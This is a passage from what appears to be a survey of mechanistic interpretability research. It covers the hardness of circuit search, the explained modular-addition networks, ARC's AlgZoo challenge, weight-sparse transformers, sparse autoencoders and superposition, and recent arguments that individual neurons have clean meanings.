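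The problem remains hard for networks with few layers or small weights, and even when the desired circuit is small. A network of 10,000 neurons contains about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five neurons, and over a thousand times as many sets of six. Adolfi and colleagues proved, assuming another standard conjecture, that no method has a running time that grows as the same power of the network's size for every circuit size.

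### Which searches are feasible

Adolfi and colleagues analysed several other searches that correspond to what interpretability researchers do. The table gives their results for cases where the inputs are known.

| What to find or decide | Result |
|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the network's output on its own | Intractable, even approximately |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | Intractable, even approximately |
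| A small set that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value | Intractable, even approximately |
| A small set whose activations on one input, copied into runs on other inputs, also carry over its output | Intractable, even approximately |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable, even approximately |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | Intractable in general, feasible if the given set is small |
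| Neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another | Feasible |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot do without | Feasible |

Adolfi and colleagues rule out only some kinds of approximation. These include fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, methods that get as close to it as one likes given more computing time, and several methods that rely on chance or make only a few mistakes. These results alone do not rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

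The results also concern circuits that match the network's output exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. This gap is significant because researchers already accept approximate matches, including the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John.

The last search in the table is feasible because its goal is much weaker. Suppose that a network gives one output when all its neurons are on and another when they are all off. If a researcher switches the neurons off one by one in any fixed order, the original output must disappear at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron switched off at that step is necessary to it. The researcher can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

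Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of existing methods. A 2023 method from Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time and leaves each one out if the behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. It can therefore produce useful circuits that are larger than necessary and differ from task to task.

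Checking a circuit on every possible input is harder still. On a single input, one can run both the circuit and the network and compare the results. But if each input consists of 100 binary values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues proved that searching for a small circuit that is correct on all inputs belongs to a class believed to be harder than NP. They suggest that this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a researcher's examples and fail on others. Guarantees beyond the tested examples require a proof, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with such guarantees.

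### What hardness means for trained networks

NP-hardness describes the worst case across a family of problems. Aaronson explains in *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science* that the term applies to problems that take an input, such as finding a group of mutual acquaintances in any crowd, not to a single yes-or-no question. So it makes no sense to call the search for one particular circuit in GPT-2 Small NP-hard. The theorem only rules out a fast method that works for every possible network. Trained networks are a tiny share of possible networks, and a fast method could work on them even if it failed on most others.

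People often solve large examples of NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Programs for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, also handle many large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues show that searches for small sufficient circuits on a known input can be translated into this problem, so researchers could try using those programs to find such circuits.

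They doubt, however, that trained networks are easy cases, and say the evidence so far "speaks against this". They point out that current methods often disagree or find circuits that are not faithful. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the methods could be failing for other reasons, such as treating single neurons as the parts when the features are spread across many.

Researchers can also explain a model's behaviour usefully without solving the hard problem of finding the smallest circuit. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Kevin Wang and colleagues could not test them all, but they identified 26 heads that account for most of the model's behaviour on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They did not prove that no smaller circuit would do. They also had far fewer parts to consider because they studied attention heads instead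 of neurons.

The theorems weaken the argument that networks should be easy to understand because researchers can read and change every number in them. The proofs assume exactly that access, and the search is still intractable. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that researchers need either methods that exploit additional knowledge about a network's structure or networks with more restricted designs.

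Researchers could use small trained networks to test how much such structure helps. A network with 20 neurons has only about a million possible sets of neurons, so a computer can try them all to find the smallest circuit, then compare it with the circuit a faster method finds. Researchers could repeat the comparison on slightly larger networks while exact search remains possible, and see whether the search time grows as steeply as in the worst case.

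## Attempts to explain small networks completely

Size does not seem to be the only obstacle to explaining a network completely. Researchers have come close with one network of more than 200,000 weights, but have so far failed with another that has only 432.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 starts again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 plus 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but still failed on most others. It could add almost any pair only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

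The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. The method has four steps:

1. It represents the number a by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does the same for b.
2. Its attention heads and neurons combine the two points, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
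3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results with a weight for each, and gives the candidate with the highest total.

The circle handles the wraparound to 0, because 113 steps lead back to the same point. The network needs several circles because one does not separate the candidate answers well. An answer that is wrong by 8 lands almost on top of the right one when k is 14, scoring 0.998, but nearly opposite it when k is 35, scoring −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and no wrong answer would exceed 2.6.

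Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores, one for each candidate answer to each pair. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger. Removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent, so the parts of the output that the explanation leaves out were slightly increasing the error.

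They also followed the mechanism through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the circular mechanism grew, but performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Then the network lost what it had memorised, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The ability that seemed to emerge suddenly had therefore been growing for a long time in parts that researchers could measure. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

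*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a different type of network, an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### A second algorithm for the same task

A slight change to a network can change the method it learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. A version whose attention heads gave every input the same fixed weight learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

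The Pizza method also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line it is. It does so with absolute values, which treat opposite directions alike. The resulting score for a candidate c is approximately

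|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor weakens the Pizza because it shrinks towards zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the network cannot distinguish these sums. It compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined got 32.8 per cent of answers right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

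The extra factor also lets researchers who look inside a network easily tell which of the two methods it uses. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores and the Clock formula only about 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks to perfect accuracy on modular addition, varying their width and degree of attention. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those for later. Modular addition is the field's best example of a fully explained task, yet the study does not explain how most of its networks solved it.

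### A network with 432 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all of them weights. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC sets an unusual standard for explaining why a network performs well: one must estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, not by running it on examples. The more practical of ARC's two tests compares this estimate with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. The estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues also weigh accuracy against computation, but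 ARC's estimates need not be guaranteed.

The stricter test, which defines full understanding, measures surprise in bits. A fact with one chance in 2ⁿ of being true by luck counts as n bits. To score an explanation, one adds up the bits for every fact about the weights that the explanation required checking, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to arrive at this network. This excludes explanations that merely list what happens in every case, because their many checks add up to more surprise than training could account for.

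The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a list of activations h by the rule

new h = ReLU(A × old h + B × the next number),

where A and B are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A third table turns the final activations into one score for each position.

The smallest example has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and picks the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. The network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided all possible inputs into six regions in which the network's scores vary linearly, and checked each region. The checks came to about 40 bits of surprise, which is plausibly the amount training had to supply. ARC could then write by hand a version that makes no errors. After this version reads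 x and then y, its two neurons hold y − x and x − y, with negative values replaced by zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position.

The 32-weight network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region would now take too many steps, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to check several regions at once. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

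The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The functions of five neurons are fairly clear. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, and the other three compute similar quantities. Most of the remaining eleven neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not say what they do. ARC built a network by hand that works on the same principle and is 99 per cent accurate, but could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. The small errors in its approximations also grew as it moved on to more complicated neurons.

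Readers have since made some progress. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one described four of the neurons with a formula involving the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those neurons' activations, though only about 95 per cent in some subsets of cases. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network became perfectly accurate when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once that is known, the remaining calculation is linear, and all the later steps reduce to a single table of numbers for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. This simplifies the calculation but still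 doesn't yield an estimate of the network's accuracy.

Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and about 1,800 runs estimate the accuracy to within roughly half a percentage point. Someone could reasonably claim to understand the network long before they could match that. The standard also concerns average accuracy, so an estimate could meet it without helping a person understand much about how the network works. ARC says its wider approach is perhaps not best described as interpretability.

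ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies untrained networks with random weights. Its method estimates how activations are distributed at each layer, without running the network or identifying what any neuron does. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. A system with many weak interactions can therefore be easy to predict on average, as the pressure of a gas is. Training makes the problem harder because it creates particular relationships between activations that these statistics don't capture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes progress on trained two-layer networks, but a general method for trained networks remains an open problem.

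### Thousands of explanations for one network

ARC struggled to find one adequate explanation, but other researchers have found too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of an explanation identify a single correct one. They used networks small enough for a computer to list all the candidate explanations.

One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logical operations can be combined in more than one way to compute this. The network might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it might check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

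Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If any activation above 0.2 counts as "true", the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 0.7 count, it computes "and". Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for more than 45,000 explanations in all.

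Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. Although this test is demanding, 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

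As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary neuron count as two explanations, and many of the 45,000 are probably nearly the same. The task is also very easy, because two binary inputs have only four combinations and an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A language model has to do far more with its neurons,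 so it may have fewer competing explanations. But larger networks had many more explanations, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger in a language model.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the options to one, since many were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as people can use them to predict and control the network's behaviour. As with rival decompositions, that works only while the explanations agree about new cases.

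*The Clock and the Pizza* suggests that the problem is often weak tests. The Clock and Pizza methods both give the right sums, so a test based on answers alone would accept either. They differ in how confident the network should be when two numbers are nearly opposite, and testing this difference settled which method the network was using.

### Training networks to be simpler

Researchers can train networks that are easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

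The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task while everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

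In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end.

In another task, the model has to close a list with either one square bracket or two. It determines which by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to known examples, because the researchers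 used it to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights predicts text better and has simpler circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

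The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the activation that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, then carried the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two trials on a four-layer model are a promising start, but they do not show that the two models work in the same way throughout.

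Small circuits for chosen tasks may also give too favourable an impression of the whole model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, picked non-zero weights at random and asked when each one matters. They removed each weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

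| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same design, so sparse training clearly helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the test, but most non-zero weights had no reliable short rule. A weight that fails the test may still have a clear role as part of a larger group.

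### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues split up a small language model using parameter decomposition, a method for finding such groups in ordinary models without retraining them to be sparse. The pieces add up to the original weights, so a weight of 5 might consist of 3 from one piece and 2 from another. Ideally, each piece, or component, corresponds to one thing the network does, even if every weight is involved in several.

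Early versions worked only on toy networks, and even the 67 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues split up are about a thousandth of the number in a 70-billion-weight model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the components of any learned decomposition may reflect the training objective used to find them rather than the network's computation. The experiments on "exclusive or" give some support to this doubt, since many incompatible accounts can pass even strict tests.

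### Why some small networks are easier than others

The network that adds modulo 113 has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC has not managed to explain. Nobody has shown that the explanation of the larger network meets ARC's standard, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, the number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

A task can have a short solution even when the network that performs it has no short explanation. A programmer can find the second-largest of ten numbers in a few lines of code, but the 432-weight network approximates that solution with 16 neurons, nearly all of which matter, and gets about one sequence in twenty wrong. A full explanation has to cover those mistakes as well as the successes, so it may be much longer than a description of the task. The adding network makes almost no mistakes and uses the same method for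 every pair of numbers, so a short account covers thousands of cases.

The successes refute the claim that explaining a trained network by its parts is impossible in principle. The adding network has hundreds of nonlinear neurons and many thousands of small weights, but it has a short, accurate explanation that held up when researchers tried to disprove it. However, modular addition has a mathematical structure that people already understood, and Gao and colleagues trained their models to have few connections, then picked three circuits for close study because they looked simple. Cases chosen this way cannot show how common simple mechanisms are in other networks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

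The failures do not necessarily carry over to large models either. ARC argues that fully understanding its networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. But a large model may do them more cleanly. A network with 16 neurons has to use each neuron for several purposes, while a larger one can keep its mechanisms separate, which may be why the larger sparse models were both more capable and easier to interpret. ARC's argument also applies only to complete explanations. Researchers found the circuit that picks out "Mary" in GPT-2 Small in 2022 without first understanding every network with a few hundred weights.

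## Whether neurons and learned features have separable meanings

The circuit that picks out "Mary" in GPT-2 Small consists of attention heads, but two thirds of the weights in each of the model's layers belong to ordinary neurons. A full explanation has to cover these neurons too, and would be easiest to write if each had one meaning that a person could state without mentioning the others. For years most researchers believed that few neurons had such a meaning, so they looked for better parts, with mixed results. Since October 2026, some of them have argued that neurons were good parts all along.

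### Neurons with several meanings

The best-known ambiguous neuron, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers use the term polysemanticity when one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes the neuron awkward to analyze as a part, because a researcher can't tell from its activation alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and switching it off disturbs the detection of both.

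Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only 5,203 descriptions, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variation in activations, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. That year researchers at Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer model were, on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

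A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to identify it. Researchers usually labelled a neuron by looking for a common theme in the sentences that activated it most. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, with several collections of text. They found that a neuron could have an obvious theme in one collection and a different one in another, so a label that seemed clear from a single collection could fail elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count this among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. The finding is stronger evidence against the labelling method than against neurons as units of analysis, since a handful of top sentences from one source is a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what a neuron does.

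### More features than neurons

The standard explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A small example shows how this can work. With two neurons, every state of the network is a point on a plane. Three features can share that plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

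feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature back, one multiplies the state's two coordinates by those of the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two active features are each read at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

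The scheme therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together. If each of three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

Real networks have far more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/64 instead of a half, so many more than 4,096 features can fit with only slight interference between any two. But the interference adds up when many features are active. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the typical error in reading a feature is about 0.16, which is only ten times the typical overlap with one of them because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. Superposition would therefore produce some of the many weak interactions that Hendrycks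 and Hiscott describe, even if every feature had a perfectly clear meaning.

Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence of superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons equally, and another raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

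If superposition is common, studying neurons directly is close to hopeless. Cammarata compares a network with superposition to a knot. The network could have packed its features into its neurons in many almost equally good ways, so we learn almost nothing from seeing two features share a neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. As the blogger Sean Goedecke describes it, they run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations at some layer, and train the autoencoder on these records. This yields a list of recurring patterns and the texts where each occurs. A person or another language model then reads the texts and labels each pattern.

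In its basic form, the autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are tables of numbers set by training, and each column of V is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

(squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

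The second term penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each state with only a few. In the example with three features, an autoencoder would receive only points on a plane. If the features mostly occurred alone, most of the points would lie along three lines from the centre, and the description with the lowest penalty would use the three true directions.

The method found many features with recognisable meanings. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. That July, a researcher wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, that they had considered superposition the field's most important open problem a year earlier, and that there had been very significant progress on it since.

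### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Finding many meaningful features does not show that the whole network can be divided into them. One check is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how well the language model still predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct next word. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for a single layer, but explaining how features affect each other across layers requires autoencoders in several.

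Bushnaq thought many outsiders had missed the problem because of how papers reported it. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10.0, and inserting the autoencoder raises it to 3.2. A paper could report that the autoencoder recovers 97 per cent of the lost performance, even though deleting a layer's activations is a very weak baseline and lowering the loss from 3.2 to 3.0 may take a great deal of training. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, largely agreed and added that researchers should also judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda also accepted the point but noted that converting loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful tools despite their errors.

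The penalty on feature strength causes some of the error. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate of that strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best value of f is 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising strength.

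A more serious difficulty is that the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same layers, changing only the random numbers they started from. On one model, Llama 3 8B, two large autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this instability among several failure modes, along with duplicate features and dead features, which never activate. One feature may also split into several when the list is longer, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers that case.

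The example on the plane shows why this happens. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An autoencoder can represent this state as two features with a total strength of 2, or as one new feature with a strength of 1. The penalty is lower for the new feature, even though the network has only three features. If the pair occurs often enough, an autoencoder with a longer list of features will include the new one. This gives a more compact description of the activations, but the network may not use the extra feature.

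In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported training detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' requests and testing them on kinds of request absent from the training examples, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, worked almost perfectly. Detectors that used a small set of autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. Probes given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations showed the same pattern, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. Following these results, the team turned away from sparse autoencoders, and by the end of the year it had adopted the more practical aims of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

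Potts is harsher in *Methodological disaster zone*. He mocks the training of sparse autoencoders as more art than science and notes that they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output.

Neither benchmark quite tests whether a network has separable features. A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects, whereas researchers wanted autoencoders to reveal things that nobody had thought to look for. The best-performing detector at Google DeepMind was itself a single direction in activation space. The result counts against autoencoders as a way of finding features, but it also shows that the model represented something like harmful intent in a form that a very simple calculation could detect.

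### Concepts that form curves

Sparse autoencoders also assume that a single number can describe each feature, measuring how strongly it is present, with zero meaning absent. Many concepts do not fit that assumption. Language models tend to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, much as the network in the last section represented numbers for addition modulo 113. "Three days later" is then a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. An autoencoder may cover the circle with seven features, one per day. Each would have a correct label, but the list would omit the order of the days, which is what makes the circle useful.

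Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, discussed such curves on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He still thinks features are linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum can read them. But he thinks a model is closer to a sparse mixture of small spaces, some nested in others, and rejects the picture of it as a bag of unrelated directions. For example, a space for days of the week might sit inside a larger one for calendar time.

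The difference matters when researchers steer a model by changing its activations to alter what it writes. Monday and Friday are about 154 degrees apart on the circle. Halfway along the straight line between them, the distance from the centre is only 22 per cent of the radius, and there is no day there. Balsam thinks this explains why Goodfire's earlier steering tool had a narrow useful range, with no effect below it and gibberish above it. Moving along the curve works much better, and has allowed the company to control, for example, the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein.

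Goodfire's replacement for the autoencoder, the block-sparse featurizer, represents each feature with a few numbers instead of one. In vision models it finds, for example, a small space for rabbits, with ears in one region and faces in another. Such a space still counts as a part for the purposes of decomposition, because researchers can label it, remove it or change the state inside it. Curved representations are therefore stronger evidence against a simple list of labels than for the complex-systems objection. They also suggest that some of the endless splitting of features came from cutting a continuous shape into pieces.

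### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron at OpenAI, argued that the field had misread its evidence. He now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. The published example of superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

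He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of them were in the retrained version. When he varied the size over a 300-fold range, the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, not neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence that at least some well-known cases of neurons responding to unrelated things were caused by flaws in a particular design. However, the evidence comes from image networks, and most of the argument about complex systems is about language models.

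For those, Cammarata gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because a neuron in this kind of model multiplies two weighted sums (after squashing one of them) and can push the network in opposite directions. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the last group contains at least 65,000 poles.

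The audit's result depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to new things during training, each an extension of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the combination look sensible, but anyone predicting when the neuron will activate still needs to know all three items, and could not have derived the last from the first. An observer could also connect almost any two things after the fact through a chain of associations. Watching neurons during training reduces that risk, because each step has to appear in the right order.

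The result also depends on whether weak activations are counted. Cammarata reports that these mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were fairly small. He also found that some apparently unrelated jobs were caused by errors in his tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to activate at random places until he noticed that the next word was often "boat". His tool had not shown this because it covered only earlier words. He advises against relying on any single score, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

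### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, neurons form groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

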